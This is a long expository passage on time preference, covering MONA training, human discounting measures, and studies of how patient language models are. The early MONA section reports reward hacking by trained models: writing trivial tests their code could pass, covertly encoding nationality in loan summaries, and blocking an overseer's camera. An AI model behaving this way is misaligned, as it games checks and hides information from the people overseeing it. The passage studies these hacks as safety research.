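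The myopic part sets γ to zero, so the training reinforces each action only for the reward it earns at that step. On its own this would produce a thoroughly short-sighted agent. The designers therefore add an approval score, in which an overseer estimates how useful the action will be later. The agent learns to maximize

immediate reward + the overseer's approval.

In the billing case, the patch might earn 10 immediate points and no approval, while the rebuild earns no immediate points but 12 points of approval. The agent rebuilds, even though its training gave no weight to anything after the current step. The foresight comes from the overseer, who must judge whether the plan looks good without waiting to see how it turns out.

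Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings:

- A language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, which bad code could pass. The MONA version scored lower on its own tests and higher on good tests that it had never seen.
- A model summarized loan applications without mentioning nationality, then decided from the summary alone. In this artificial data, nationality always predicted the right answer. Ordinary training taught the model to smuggle it into the tone of the summary, and the MONA version made about the best decisions possible without it.
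- In a small grid world, an agent could block a camera with one box and then earn points for two. Agents with a long horizon did so. The agent with a horizon of one step did not.

In the loan task, the hack returned when the approval score came from running the rest of the task and grading the result. The method doesn't prevent hacks that take one step, such as flattering the user in a single reply, and it rules out good plans that the overseer can't understand. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for 2025 systems, because they considered the risks from those systems limited. Their programming test was somewhat artificial because they first prompted the model to program badly so that training had something to improve.

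### The training discount factor and the trained model

MONA distinguishes the discount factor used in training from the resulting model's time preference. Its agents were trained with a discount factor of zero and still did work whose benefit came later. Similarly, Farquhar and colleagues note that language models write coherent paragraphs even though pretraining rewards them for predicting one token at a time. They also caution that, although MONA removes the incentive for long-term scheming that reinforcement learning would supply, a model could have acquired long-term aims elsewhere in its training.

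The discount factor, γ, is part of the training program. It affects which actions become more likely, but the finished network contains only weights, not γ itself. Training with a high γ doesn't guarantee patience. If quick patches happened to earn the most reward in every training episode, the agent could learn a habit of patching whenever a test fails, much as shard theory would predict, and keep that habit in a job where patience works better.

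It is also unclear whether such a habit would carry over from one kind of choice to another. An agent trained on code with γ at 0.99 per command has not practiced deciding what $100 in 30 days is worth. To test this directly, researchers could train copies of one model that differ only in γ, then offer each copy the same dated rewards with and without a front-end delay. None of the experiments described here did this, so a developer who knows the value of γ still has to measure the model's patience from its choices.

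## How time preference is measured, and what each test can show

Researchers usually measure patience with a short set of choices between money sooner and money later. They tend to collect all the answers in one sitting, which is enough to measure impatience but not to show whether someone later abandons a plan.

### The Kirby questionnaire

*Heroin addicts have higher discount rates for delayed rewards than non-drug-using controls* (Kirby, Petry and Bickel, 1999) introduced a widely used set of 27 choices, now known as the Kirby questionnaire. Each choice is between an amount of money now and a larger amount after a week to six months. The 56 heroin addicts had an average discount rate twice that of the 60 controls.

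For every item, there is one value of k at which a hyperbolic discounter would find the two options equally good. If A₁ is the immediate amount and A₂ is the amount after D days, they are equal when A₁ = A₂ / (1 + kD), so

k = (A₂ − A₁) / (A₁ × D).

One item offers $31 now or $85 in 7 days. Someone with no preference between them has a k of (85 − 31) / (31 × 7), or about 0.25 a day. Someone who takes the $31 must have a higher k, and someone who waits a lower one. A k of 0.25 is very high, since it means a reward loses half its value in four days. It is also the top of the questionnaire's range, which *Differential relationships between discount rates and health behaviors* gives as 0.00016 to 0.25. People who always take the smaller amount therefore all get the same score, however impatient they are.

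The other items narrow down a person's k. Someone might take 14 now over 25 in 19 days, which implies a k above 0.041. If they would also wait 13 days for 35 instead of taking 15 now, that implies a k below 0.10. *Temporal discounting in major depressive disorder* scores this person at 0.064, the geometric mean of the two limits. If no single k fits all of someone's answers, Kirby's method uses the value that agrees with the most answers, as CamCOPS's *Kirby Monetary Choice Questionnaire (MCQ)* explains. The 27 items form nine groups of three, with nearly the same k within each group, which helps show how consistently a person answers. *Perceived food palatability, blood glucose level and future discounting* treats a score as unusable if consistency is below 80 per cent.

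The questionnaire produces a k for everyone, whether or not they discount hyperbolically. A person who discounts at a constant 1 per cent a day would take $19 now over $25 in 53 days, but would choose $25 in 19 days over $14 now. Those answers put k between 0.006 and 0.041, although this person's preferences never reverse. In *Addictive use of digital devices in young children*, the share of items on which a child chose to wait correlated at −0.98 with the logarithm of k. The score mostly ranks people by impatience and provides very little information about the shape of their discount function.

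### Indifference points and fitted curves

To learn the shape of the discount curve, researchers measure indifference points at several delays. An indifference point is the delayed amount that a chooser would be equally willing to take as a fixed immediate amount. Many procedures instead fix the delayed amount and search for the matching immediate amount, which gives the same information.

In *An exploration of relationships between associative and non-associative measures of inhibition*, the delayed amount was always £1,000 and the delay ranged from a week to two years. The immediate offer started at £5 and rose until the participant took it in half of the blocks, and started at £1,000 and fell until they refused it in the other half. The researchers averaged the two results, which helps to cancel any tendency to repeat the previous answer. There were no offers between £250 and £550, so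 the result could be imprecise.

A computer then finds the k whose curve passes closest to the points. Suppose someone values £1,000 in six months at £524 now, and £1,000 in two years at £215 now. A hyperbola with k at 0.005 a day fits both answers. An exponential curve that fits the first predicts only £75 for the second, so these answers do count against a constant discount rate.

They still don't amount to a preference reversal. A researcher can predict a reversal from the curve only by assuming that the person will apply the same curve again from each new date. Sozou's agent, for example, would not do this.

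Other ways to find an indifference point have different drawbacks. Cheung (2024), in *Time Preference*, describes the choice list that Enke and colleagues used, which shows where a person switches from one option to the other. Researchers can also ask for the matching amount directly, but it is hard to explain to participants how an honest answer would affect their payment. A third method, which is quick, adjusts each offer based on the previous answer, but some economists worry that participants will refuse good early offers to get better ones.

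Economists normally pay participants for at least one of their choices, drawn at random, so that any answer could cost them money. Cheung cites two recent reviews that found hypothetical payments made no difference to measured impatience or present bias. This is mildly reassuring for research on language models, whose rewards are nearly always hypothetical. The finding may not carry over to models, though, because they lack people's experience of spending real money.

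### Convex time budgets

The calculations so far assume that $100 is worth twice as much as $50. If it is worth less, they overstate impatience. Suppose a woman values money at the square root of its amount, and a year's delay multiplies that value by 0.9. She is indifferent between $81 now and $100 in a year, because √81 = 0.9 × √100. A researcher who assumed that value was proportional to the amount would conclude that a year's delay multiplies it by 0.81.

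James Andreoni and Charles Sprenger addressed this problem in 2012 with convex time budgets. The chooser divides a sum between two dates, and whatever she moves to the later date earns interest. "Convex" means that she can choose any mixture of the two payments. Suppose she has $100, and each dollar she moves to next year becomes $1.25. If value were proportional to the amount, she would move all of it, because each dollar moved would be worth 0.9 × $1.25 to her now, which is more than $1. If value instead grew with the square root of the amount, her best choice would be to keep about $50 now and receive about $63 next year.

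The researcher repeats the question with different interest rates and dates. The effect of the interest rate on her split shows how quickly the value of extra money to her falls as the amount grows, and the effect of the dates shows how she discounts. Cheung reports that studies using this approach find that value is nearly proportional to the amount, so the correction is small. Adding a front-end delay to both dates tests stationarity, but if she makes all the divisions on one day, the test can't show whether she would later revise them.

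### Asking again when the date arrives

A front-end delay, added to both rewards in a single session, tests stationarity. In Keren and Roelofsma (1995), 82 per cent of people preferred the smaller reward when it was immediate, but only 37 per cent did when both rewards were 26 weeks further away. *Four days later in Cincinnati* (Read, Frederick and Airoldi, 2012) uses an example to show why such answers need not lead to a change of mind. A boy wants to buy his girlfriend a present for her birthday in three weeks. He would take $100 now over $110 in four weeks, but $110 in 30 weeks over $100 in 26. By week 26 the birthday has passed, so he still prefers to wait for the $110.

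To test time consistency, the researcher has to ask again when the earlier payment comes due. Halevy did this with three choice lists, each of which offered students $100 or an amount between $99 and $110 a week later:

- List A, answered in week 0, offered the $100 immediately.
- List B, also answered in week 0, offered it in week 4.
- List C, answered in week 4, offered it immediately.

A student who switches at the same point in lists A and B has stationary preferences. A student who switches at the same point in B and C is time consistent, because both lists involve the same payments on the same dates. If a student switches at the same point in A and C, the calendar date of the question makes no difference.

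| Switching points | Students, out of 117 |
|---|---|
| All three the same | 41 |
| B and C the same, A different | 15 |
| A and B the same, C different | 25 |
| A and C the same, B different | 12 |
| All three different | 24 |

On this strict count, 56 students, or 48 per cent, were time consistent. The proportion rises to 60 per cent if differences of up to $1 count as agreement. The standard account of present bias predicts that students will be equally impatient in A and C and more patient in B, but only 3 of the 117 students fitted that pattern. The 25 students in the third row would have passed a test with a front-end delay, but they changed their minds four weeks later.

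Of the 61 inconsistent students, 37 became less patient when the payment came due and 24 became more patient, a difference that could be due to chance. Halevy suspects that a shortage of cash caused some of the impatience, since 18 of the 37 had taken the immediate $100 in every row of list A or list C. A student who runs out of money in week 4 has a new reason to want $100, so their impatience isn't clearly a preference reversal.

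Read and colleagues asked the same question using Amazon gift certificates. In their second experiment, 201 Americans chose between $20 in three weeks and $21 in five weeks. Three weeks later they got an unexpected chance to choose again, with the $20 now available within an hour. Nineteen people switched to the $20 and twenty to the $21.

Their first experiment followed 128 people over four Tuesdays. In the first week, 47 per cent chose the smaller amount when it was due within a day, compared with 38 or 39 per cent when it was due later. So within a single session, the group was less patient about immediate rewards. But over the following weeks, participants switched towards the smaller, sooner amount 44 times and towards the larger, later one 42 times, so the group showed no overall tendency to switch to the sooner reward.

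Random answering produces switches in both directions equally often, so only a surplus in one direction suggests that the dates had an effect.

Other studies did find more switches in one direction than the other, though not always in the same direction. Read and colleagues counted 26 switches to the smaller amount and 4 to the larger among the patients in a substance abuse programme whom Ainslie and Haendel studied in 1983. A 2009 study of business students by Serdar Sayman and Ayse Öncüler found 29 switches to the smaller amount and 66 to the larger. Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen had people choose a snack a week ahead and again just before eating it, and found 70 switches from fruit to junk food and 5 from junk food to fruit.

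Read and colleagues explain the snack result as Loewenstein would: snacks arouse an appetite that a gift certificate hardly does. Their own experiments involved a difference of only £1 or $1, so they don't rule out reversals over larger sums. But the experiments are good evidence that nearness alone doesn't always produce reversals.

Even a second round of questions can mislead if people have learned something in between. One woman in the gift-certificate study switched to the $20 because she had remembered her husband's birthday. Read and colleagues make the same objection to the childbirth study Loewenstein used. They say that nearly all the women who changed their minds about anaesthesia were having their first baby, and may have discovered how much labour hurts. Loewenstein reported that experienced mothers reversed too, so the two accounts conflict.

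### Adapting the tests to a language model

Cheung recommends asking participants again at a later date only when present bias is a study's main concern, because such studies are hard to organize and participants drop out. Neither problem arises with a language model, but a model's answer can depend on features of the question that would hardly affect a person.

Many models have an order bias, a tendency to pick an option for its position in the list. An experimenter should therefore put each option first in half of the questions, and separately swap the labels so that "A" doesn't always mean the smaller reward. This gives four versions of every question. If a model chooses the larger, later reward in 90 per cent of runs when that option comes first and in 50 per cent when it comes second, the 40-point gap is better evidence of order bias than the 70 per cent average is of patience. Convex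 time budgets avoid lists of options, though a model might favour round numbers such as an even split.

Each question also needs a fresh context. A model given a whole choice list at once may work out a neat switching point from the pattern, and one given its earlier answers may repeat them to stay consistent. Halevy had a similar concern and did not let students see list B when they filled in list C.

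The experimenter should then sample many answers. Suppose a model takes the smaller reward 40 per cent of the time when it is distant and 55 per cent when it is near. With 20 runs at each date, the 15-point gap is about one standard error, so it could easily be chance. With 200 runs, it is about three standard errors. Repeating one prompt measures only how much the answers to that prompt vary, so some runs should use other amounts and wordings.

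A preference reversal requires a change in which reward the agent chooses more often. Even a reliable shift in how often it chooses each reward can fall short of that. The patient exponential agent in the earlier table valued the two rewards at $44 and $67 in advance, and at $60 and $90 when the first came due. If it sometimes makes mistakes, but fewer when the gap in value is wider, it will choose the larger reward more often as the first reward's date approaches. An impatient exponential agent may choose the smaller reward more often for the same reason.

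What an answer shows also depends on how the question is worded. "Which would you choose?" is about the model's own choice, though the model may reply that it has no use for money. "Which should I choose?" is a request for advice, and a good adviser might recommend $60 today to someone with an overdue bill. "Which would most people choose?" is a request for a prediction, and a model could accurately predict human impatience without being impatient itself. Experimenters should analyse these answers separately and, where possible, give the model a task in which it has to act on its choice.

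A model may also recognize the test. Published papers include the Kirby items and explain what they measure, so a model might give the answer it associates with the questionnaire. Experimenters can check for this by comparing the original items with new ones that have nearly the same k, such as $34 now or $93 in 7 days in place of $31 now or $85 in 7 days. If the model is much more patient on the published items, it has probably learned something about them in particular. Experimenters can also ask, in a separate copy of the conversation, what the question seems designed to find out. A correct guess doesn't prove that recognition affected the choice, but comparing runs with and without a correct guess would give some indication.

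### What elapsed time can mean for a model

Since a model registers time only through its context, the experimenter has to represent the delay between two questions there. (Actually waiting would only add the risk that the company replaces the model, so that the second answer comes from a different chooser.)

The simplest test is to change the current date given in the prompt. The first prompt says today is 1 March and offers $60 on 31 March or $100 on 10 April. The second is identical except that it says today is 31 March. This corresponds to Halevy's lists B and C, because the payments and their dates stay the same and only the date of the question changes.

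*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models by offering each a near pair of rewards and a distant pair in separate calls. The models answered on a seven-point scale. Their answers counted as hyperbolic discounting if they favoured the smaller reward in the near pair and the larger one in the distant pair. This tests stationarity, because the payment dates change while the date of the question stays the same.

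A test at one sitting misclassified many of Halevy's students, but it may be enough for a model without memory. If the prompt mentions only delays, such as "now or in 7 days", the questions on list A and list C are word for word the same. Apart from chance, the model must give the same answers to both, so it satisfies time invariance. Halevy's theorem then implies that it is time consistent exactly when its preferences are stationary, so the test would classify it correctly.

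This argument no longer applies once the context contains calendar dates or a record of the past. A model may associate 31 March with the end of a financial quarter. An agent that can read its earlier plan may follow it simply because it can read it, as a person might keep a promise. The experimenter is then also testing the effects of the date and the plan.

The other way to represent time is to have the agent carry out real tasks. It writes a plan at step 1 and reaches the smaller reward at step 200. This is closer to how people use agents, but other things change besides the distance to the reward. The log gets longer, tests produce new results, and the surrounding software may drop the plan to save space.

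An experimenter can deal with much of this by copying the context, which is impossible with a person. Just before the choice, one copy might be told that the smaller reward is available now, and another that it is 200 steps away. The two histories are otherwise identical, so the average difference across many such pairs must come from the stated distance.

### A test for salience-driven reversals

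The same method could show whether an agent reverses its preference because a near reward is vivid. Suppose the billing example is changed so that the patch earns 10 points on day 20 and the rebuild earns 15 points on day 30. The agent can do only one, and the instructions guarantee the points for whichever it chooses.

On day 1 the agent reads the scoring rule, chooses an option and records its plan in a file. The experimenter adds a log of routine work and makes four copies of the context, all containing the plan. The date is day 1 in two copies and day 20 in the other two. At each date, one copy describes the patch neutrally, as a change that makes the failing test pass. The other gives the same facts in vivid language, with a red dashboard that turns green. The agent then makes a final choice in each copy.

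Each explanation predicts a different pattern. The percentages below are invented, and show how often an agent might choose the patch.

| Explanation | Day 1, neutral | Day 1, vivid | Day 20, neutral | Day 20, vivid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep, steady discounting | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Reversal caused by nearness alone | 20% | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| General sensitivity to wording | 20% | 45% | 20% | 45% |
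| Salience-driven reversal | 20% | 20% | 20% | 60% |

In the last row, changing the date reverses the agent's preference only when the description is vivid. Real results would probably be a mixture of these patterns, so the experimenter should subtract the effect of vividness on day 1 from its effect on day 20, which gives 40 points in the last row. The standard error of this difference is at most 10 points with 100 runs in each condition, and at most 5 with 400.

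The two copies on day 1 also show how often the agent changes its choice when the reward has come no closer. Without this comparison, an experimenter who looked only at runs in which the agent had planned to rebuild could mistake random variation for a loss of self-control, because every change in those runs is a switch to the patch.

The experimenter also needs to check comprehension to rule out a planning failure. After the choice, in another copy, the experimenter asks how many points each option earns, when it earns them and whether the agent can do both. Asking beforehand would draw attention to the later reward and could change the result. If an agent chose the patch and gets these answers wrong, it may have misunderstood the task. The experimenter should report the results with and without such runs, since vivid wording might itself cause misunderstandings.

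Making sure that the two descriptions carry the same information is harder. A model could reasonably take a flashing red warning to mean that someone wants the fault fixed at once. Both descriptions should therefore state that the software generates the display automatically and that its style has nothing to do with urgency. Readers who see only one description should also be able to answer the same factual questions as well as readers who see only the other.

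Finally, the experimenter should repeat the comparison with both rewards due on day 20, to check whether the vivid description attracts the agent to the patch just as strongly when the rebuild involves no extra wait.

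## What language models choose between money now and money later

Most published experiments on language models are simpler than the design just described. They repeatedly ask a model to choose between two sums of money at two dates, then fit a discount function to its answers. The results can show the steepness and shape of the model's discount curve, but they can reveal a preference reversal only if the experimenter also changes how far away both sums are.

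### Steep discounting in GPT-4

In *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, Goli and Singh (2023) examined whether market researchers could use language models in place of human survey respondents. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI's main models at the time, choose between two payments in tokens, a made-up survey currency. The earlier payment was always 1,000 tokens in one month. The later one was larger and came 1 to 36 months after the first. The extra amount corresponded to yearly interest of 5 to 200 per cent, so the later payment ranged from 1,004 tokens one month after the first to 27,000 tokens three years after it.

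This gave 63 questions, which the models answered in 22 languages. Goli and Singh asked each question in a fresh context and put each option first half the time. Their invitation to take part sometimes produced the reply that an AI has no preferences, so they replaced the model's reply with a sentence agreeing to act as a survey participant. The answers therefore describe a model in that role.

GPT-4 chose the later payment only 16 per cent of the time. Harrison, Lau and Williams estimated in 2002 that people in Denmark discount money at about 28 per cent a year. Someone with that discount rate would choose the later payment at four of the seven interest rates, or 57 per cent of the time. Someone who waited only when the interest was 200 per cent would choose it about as often as GPT-4 did.

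A share like this mixes impatience with randomness, since a model that answered carelessly would also take the later payment now and then. To separate the two, Goli and Singh assumed that the chance of choosing the sooner payment is

S^(1/μ) / (S^(1/μ) + L^(1/μ)).

S and L are the values of the sooner and later payments, discounted at a constant yearly rate, and μ measures how random the choices are. If L is half of S, the model takes the later payment 20 per cent of the time when μ is 0.5, and almost never when μ is close to zero. A computer then finds the discount rate and the μ that best match the answers.

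GPT-4's discount rate was 119 per cent a year in English, with dollars in place of tokens, which makes $100 due in a year worth $46 now. Human experiments found rates of 4 to 30 per cent. In Danish, with kroner, GPT-4's rate was 129 per cent, compared with 25 and 28 per cent in human experiments. The rate fell when GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning first, but it was still above 100 per cent in many languages.

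These rates are evidence of plain impatience. Present bias can't explain them because the sooner payment was always a month away, so any extra weight on immediate money would not have affected the choice. The result doesn't show what GPT-4 would have chosen if the sooner payment had been immediate.

The risk of not being paid may also have influenced GPT-4's choices. Goli and Singh sorted its written reasons by topic and found that risk and uncertainty came up more often as the gap between the payments grew. That would fit Sozou's explanation of discounting as a response to risk. But the written reasons may not have produced the choices, so guaranteeing both payments in the prompt would be a better test.

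GPT-4's choices varied widely by language, and it waited in 29 per cent of them in Malay but 4.9 per cent in Russian. Some economists have reported that people save more if their language lets them talk about the future in the present tense, as German does with "I go to the cinema tomorrow". GPT-4's answers followed this pattern, with discount rates of 172 to 195 per cent for ten such languages and 195 to 221 per cent for the other twelve. With written reasoning, the rates fell to 121 to 137 per cent and 130 to 147 per cent, and the two ranges overlapped.

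This is weak evidence that grammar made the difference, because languages differ in other ways, such as who writes in them and about what. The ranking of languages by patience also changed considerably between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which would be surprising if it depended on a fixed feature of each language.

### Answers that ignored the amounts

GPT-3.5 chose the later payment 22 per cent of the time, more often than GPT-4, but this is weak evidence of patience because that share hardly changed as the interest rate rose from 5 to 200 per cent. When asked to wait an extra three years, it was about as likely to refuse 27,000 tokens as 1,157.

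Goli and Singh call this a lexicographic preference, which means comparing the dates first and considering the amounts only if the dates are equal, as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when the first letters match. GPT-3.5 was able to compare amounts, since it responded to them when both payments came at the same time. The label isn't exact, however, because GPT-3.5 didn't take the earlier payment every time, as a strictly lexicographic chooser would have.

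No discount rate describes answers that ignore the amounts of money on offer, and Goli and Singh did not estimate one for GPT-3.5. An agent with a steep discount rate would still wait for a large enough payment. GPT-3.5 had the amounts in its context and didn't use them, which is closer to a planning failure than to impatience.

In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) checked for this kind of failure before measuring discounting. They had nine models choose between an immediate sum of $0 to $1,000 and $1,000 paid between one month and 50 years later. Each model answered each of the 217 pairs 100 times. To pass, a model had to value the $1,000 less the later it came and prefer some money to none.

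Only GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro passed. Two of the smallest models gave valuations that did not fall steadily as the delay grew. For example, a model would fail if it valued $1,000 in 20 years at $50 today but $1,000 in 50 years at $100. The other four, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude 2.1, sometimes chose $0 now over money later.

A hyperbolic discounter gives every delayed reward some value, however large its discount rate k, so it would always rather have $1,000 in 50 years than nothing today. An experimenter who skipped the check might have recorded these four models as extremely impatient, even though their answers don't reflect any trade-off between money and time.

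Newer models can fail in a similar way. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues set a deadline that ruled out the ten-year option, their small model chose that option about equally often whether it paid $100,000 or $500,000. They asked 29 other models the same questions. Only leading commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude models, respected the deadline at least 95 per cent of the time. The smaller Claude models did so using a crude two-way rule that failed when the deadline was longer.

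### Hyperbolic curves

For the three models that passed their check, Ross and colleagues found the immediate sum at which each was equally likely to take the money now or wait for the delayed sum, then fitted a hyperbola to these values. All three models discounted delayed money more steeply than the people in a 1991 experiment by Rachlin, Raineri and Cross, whose procedure Ross and colleagues copied. The hyperbola accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in GPT-4's valuations and 97 per cent in GPT-4 Turbo's, but only 57 per cent in Gemini's.

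These figures show that a hyperbola describes the two GPT-4 models well. Ross and colleagues report no exponential fit for comparison, so a constant discount rate might also describe the models well. The researchers conclude that the models are "much more irrational than rational" about time, but acknowledge that economists have not agreed on a rational rate. Steep discounting can be consistent over time, so showing that the models are irrational would take other evidence. Ross and colleagues changed the wording of the original experiments but could not rule out that the models had seen those experiments in training.

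In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) compared the two discount functions directly. They offered models a choice between $1,000 now and 0.5 to 30 times as much after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the multiple at which the model was indifferent. If a model is indifferent between $1,000 now and $2,000 in a year, the two functions predict different multiples for longer delays.

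| Delay | Multiple wanted, hyperbolic | Multiple wanted, exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2 | 2 |
| 24 months | 3 | 4 |
| 36 months | 4 | 8 |
| 48 months | 5 | 16 |
| 60 months | 6 | 32 |

A hyperbolic discount curve fit GPT-4o's answers well, while an exponential curve fit them poorly. Across models, the hyperbolic fit improved with scale and the exponential fit got worse.

The table suggests that a model could look hyperbolic without any change in its patience, if it used simple interest to calculate how much a later payment should be. The hyperbolic column rises by the same amount each year, as a debt does under simple interest, while the exponential column doubles each year, as a debt can under compound interest. Using simple interest here would be a calculation error, like those that Enke and colleagues found in people. Their method of replacing each month of delay with a fixed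 percentage cut could test for this error in a model.

Mazeika and colleagues left out models whose answers did not form a consistent curve, which is reasonable because no formula fits erratic answers. But this means the trend with scale applies only to models with regular answers, and Ross and colleagues had found regular answers in only three of nine models.

Mazeika and colleagues also interpret the hyperbolic shape as a sign that larger models put considerable weight on the future. This confuses the curve's shape with its steepness, since a model can discount hyperbolically and still care very little about the future. If a hyperbola and an exponential both halve a reward's value over the first 10 months, the hyperbola leaves more value after 60 months, 14 per cent compared with 1.6. But a hyperbola with a k of 1 per month loses half the value in the first month and leaves only 1.6 per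 cent after 60 months.

One option was always available immediately, as in the experiment by Ross and colleagues, so neither study observed a preference reversal. The curves predict a reversal for some pairs of sums, but confirming it requires a second question with both payments further in the future.

### Near and distant pairs

Malberg and colleagues did ask the second question, using a near and a distant pair of rewards. They ran this test 1,000 times, in different business situations, on each of 20 models released by the autumn of 2024. The smaller reward in the near pair was available at once, and the models could reason before they answered.

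The seven-point answer scale makes the results harder to interpret than a simple choice would. The score is usually the difference between the two answers divided by the larger one. Suppose 7 means a strong preference for the smaller, earlier reward and 1 a strong preference for the larger, later one. A model that answers 6 for the near pair and 3 for the distant pair scores (6 − 3) / 6 = 0.5. A positive score means that the model preferred the larger reward more strongly when both rewards were distant, as a hyperbolic discounter would, while random answers score zero on average.

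The average was 0.24. GPT-4o scored 0.22, which agrees in direction with the hyperbola that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to its answers. For families with a smaller and a larger model, the scores were:

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.03 (mini) | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.11 (8B) | 0.38 (405B) |
| Mistral | 0.23 (Small) | 0.22 (Large) |
| Gemini 1.5 | 0.29 (Flash) | 0.15 (Pro) |
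| Gemma 2 | 0.35 (9B) | 0.18 (27B) |
| WizardLM-2 | 0.26 (7B) | 0.02 (8x22B) |

Larger models scored higher in two of these families and lower in three, with almost no difference in the Mistral pair. So the effect of moving both rewards further away did not grow reliably with model size, although Mazeika and colleagues found that the hyperbolic fit improved reliably with size. Both results can be right, because a better fit only means the answers lie closer to some hyperbola, which may be shallow.

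A model can get a positive score without reversing its preference. One that moves from 7 to 5, for example, scores 0.29 but prefers the smaller reward both times. An impatient agent that discounts exponentially might well answer this way, because delaying both rewards shrinks the gap between their values without changing their order. The formula also exaggerates changes at the low end of the scale. A move from 2 to 1 scores 0.5, while a move from 7 to 6 scores 0.14.

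Microsoft's small model Phi-3.5 averaged 0.80, which is possible under the usual formula only if it switched from preferring the smaller reward to preferring the larger in a large share of the pairs. The highest possible score is 0.86, for a move from 7 to 1 on the scale, and even a move from the midpoint to the far end scores only 0.75. The next highest score was 0.42, for the Chinese model Qwen2.5 72B, and that could come from switches in some pairs or from weaker shifts in many.

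A score near zero does not prove that a model is consistent either. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model, scored 0.00, but across all the biases in the study it failed to pick an option in a third of its tests.

This was a test of stationarity, which shows whether a model's preferences are time-consistent only if the model has no memory and sees delays instead of calendar dates. If those conditions held, Phi-3.5's result is good evidence of time-inconsistent preferences, and the average across models is weaker evidence. The tests did not include an agent that had written down a plan to wait and could read it when the smaller reward came due.

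### Why models look patient in one study and impatient in another

In the first two experiments, GPT-4 was less patient than people. But in 2026, Rios-Sialer and colleagues reported that the models they tested with the Kirby questionnaire were more patient than people. The models' k was below 0.005 a day, 3 to 8 times lower than the 0.013 of human controls, which implies a range of about 0.0016 to 0.0043. At the human k, $100 in 30 days is worth $72 now, compared with $89 at a k of 0.0043 and $95 at 0.0016.

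Much of the contradiction disappears once the results are on the same scale. The table converts each discount rate into the present value of $100. For the two rows based on yearly rates, it assumes a constant rate from today.

| Chooser | $100 in 30 days | $100 in 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| Human controls, Kirby questionnaire | $72 | $30 |
| Models, Kirby questionnaire | $89 to $95 | $56 to $78 |
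| GPT-4, in dollars (Goli and Singh) | $94 | $68 |
| People in the dollar experiments that Goli and Singh cite | $98 to $100 | $88 to $98 |

Goli and Singh considered GPT-4 impatient, but it falls within the range of the models that Rios-Sialer and colleagues considered patient. The two human comparison groups differ in patience much more than the models do. Whether a model seems more or less patient than "humans" therefore depends heavily on which human experiment it is compared with.

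People's discount rates vary this much partly because the questions differ. The Kirby items use small sums and fairly short delays. People usually discount small sums more steeply than large ones, and their yearly rates are higher over short delays than over long ones. Over three months, Thaler's subjects had a k of about 0.011 a day, close to that of the Kirby controls. The experiments that Goli and Singh cite covered longer periods, and the ones they matched most closely found yearly rates of 30 per cent or less.

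The choice of human benchmark can't fully explain the disagreement, because Ross and colleagues and Rios-Sialer and colleagues both compared models with people who had faced similar questions, yet reached opposite conclusions. Differences between the models may explain it, since one study tested large commercial models from 2023 and early 2024 and the other tested more recent models, including small ones. Mazeika and colleagues gave the same questions to models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, but they compared the shape of the models' curves, not their steepness, so their comparison doesn't help settle this.

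The studies also gave the models different roles. Goli and Singh cast them as survey participants paid in tokens, and Malberg and colleagues cast them as managers, while Mazeika and colleagues asked which of two states of the world they would prefer. Ross and colleagues required the answer before the reason, so the model could not write out a calculation of the value of waiting first, whereas Malberg and colleagues let it reason freely. Any of these differences could change how patient a model appears, and no two of the studies differ in only one of them. The models may also have recognized the published Kirby items.

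Another explanation is that models adjust their discount rate to the question less than people do. A model with a k of 0.003 a day for every sum and delay would value $100 in 30 days at $92. The average Kirby control values it at $72, so the model would look patient. The same model would value $1,000 in three years at $233, while a person who discounts at 28 per cent a year values it at $477, so the model would look impatient. It discounts the same way in both cases but is compared with different people.

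The evidence is mixed. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that models' time preferences were unstable across contexts, which is evidence against a single fixed discount curve. But their contexts differed in more than the size of the sums and the length of the delays. A direct test would give one model the Kirby items, Goli and Singh's questions, and the 50-year questions from Ross and colleagues, all in the same role and with the same instructions about reasoning.

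## How wording, order and role change a model's choice

Studies may disagree about how patient models are partly because experimenters gave the models different roles and instructions. If a model's choice changes with the prompt while the amounts and dates stay the same, a discount function alone can't explain the shift, but the shift may have nothing to do with temptation.

Suppose a model is asked to choose between $60 today and $100 in 10 days. Its answer might change when the two options swap places, which would be a position effect. If told to focus on the present, it might take the $60 because it is following the instruction. If asked to answer as a student with an overdue bill, it might take the $60 because it is playing that role. It might also take the $60 because the prompt describes three crisp $20 bills lying on the desk. Only this last effect, salience, would match accounts of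 human choice in which an uncovered marshmallow or the smell of cookies draws people to a near reward without any instruction to prefer it.

### The order of the options

Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested 30 models on 960 versions of their investment question, the choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. The versions combined three larger sums ($100,000, $300,000 and $500,000) with two orders, two sets of labels (a and b, or x and y), eight framings and ten deadline conditions, one with no deadline. Some framings changed the decision-maker, for instance to a committee or the head of a household. In others, the researchers asked for a particular kind of reasoning, or stressed trade-offs or long-term thinking.

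Without a deadline, each model answered 48 questions in each order. The table shows how often five of the models chose the ten-year option.

| Model | Six-month option first | Ten-year option first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 23% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 17% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 83% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 92% | 94% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 92% | 100% | 96% |

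Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly chose whichever option came second, although its average of 55 per cent suggests a slight preference for waiting. Swapping the options changed its answer on at least 77 per cent of the questions. It chose the ten-year option in both orders on at most 17 per cent, and the six-month option in both orders on at most 6 per cent.

A model might choose to wait about 50 per cent of the time for three different reasons. It might choose at random. It might have firm preferences, always waiting for $300,000 or more but never for less than $200,000, in an experiment where half the offers are large and half are small. Or it might always pick the second option listed and have no preference between the investments. Comparing its answers under the two orders identifies the third case, and repeating each question distinguishes the first from the second.

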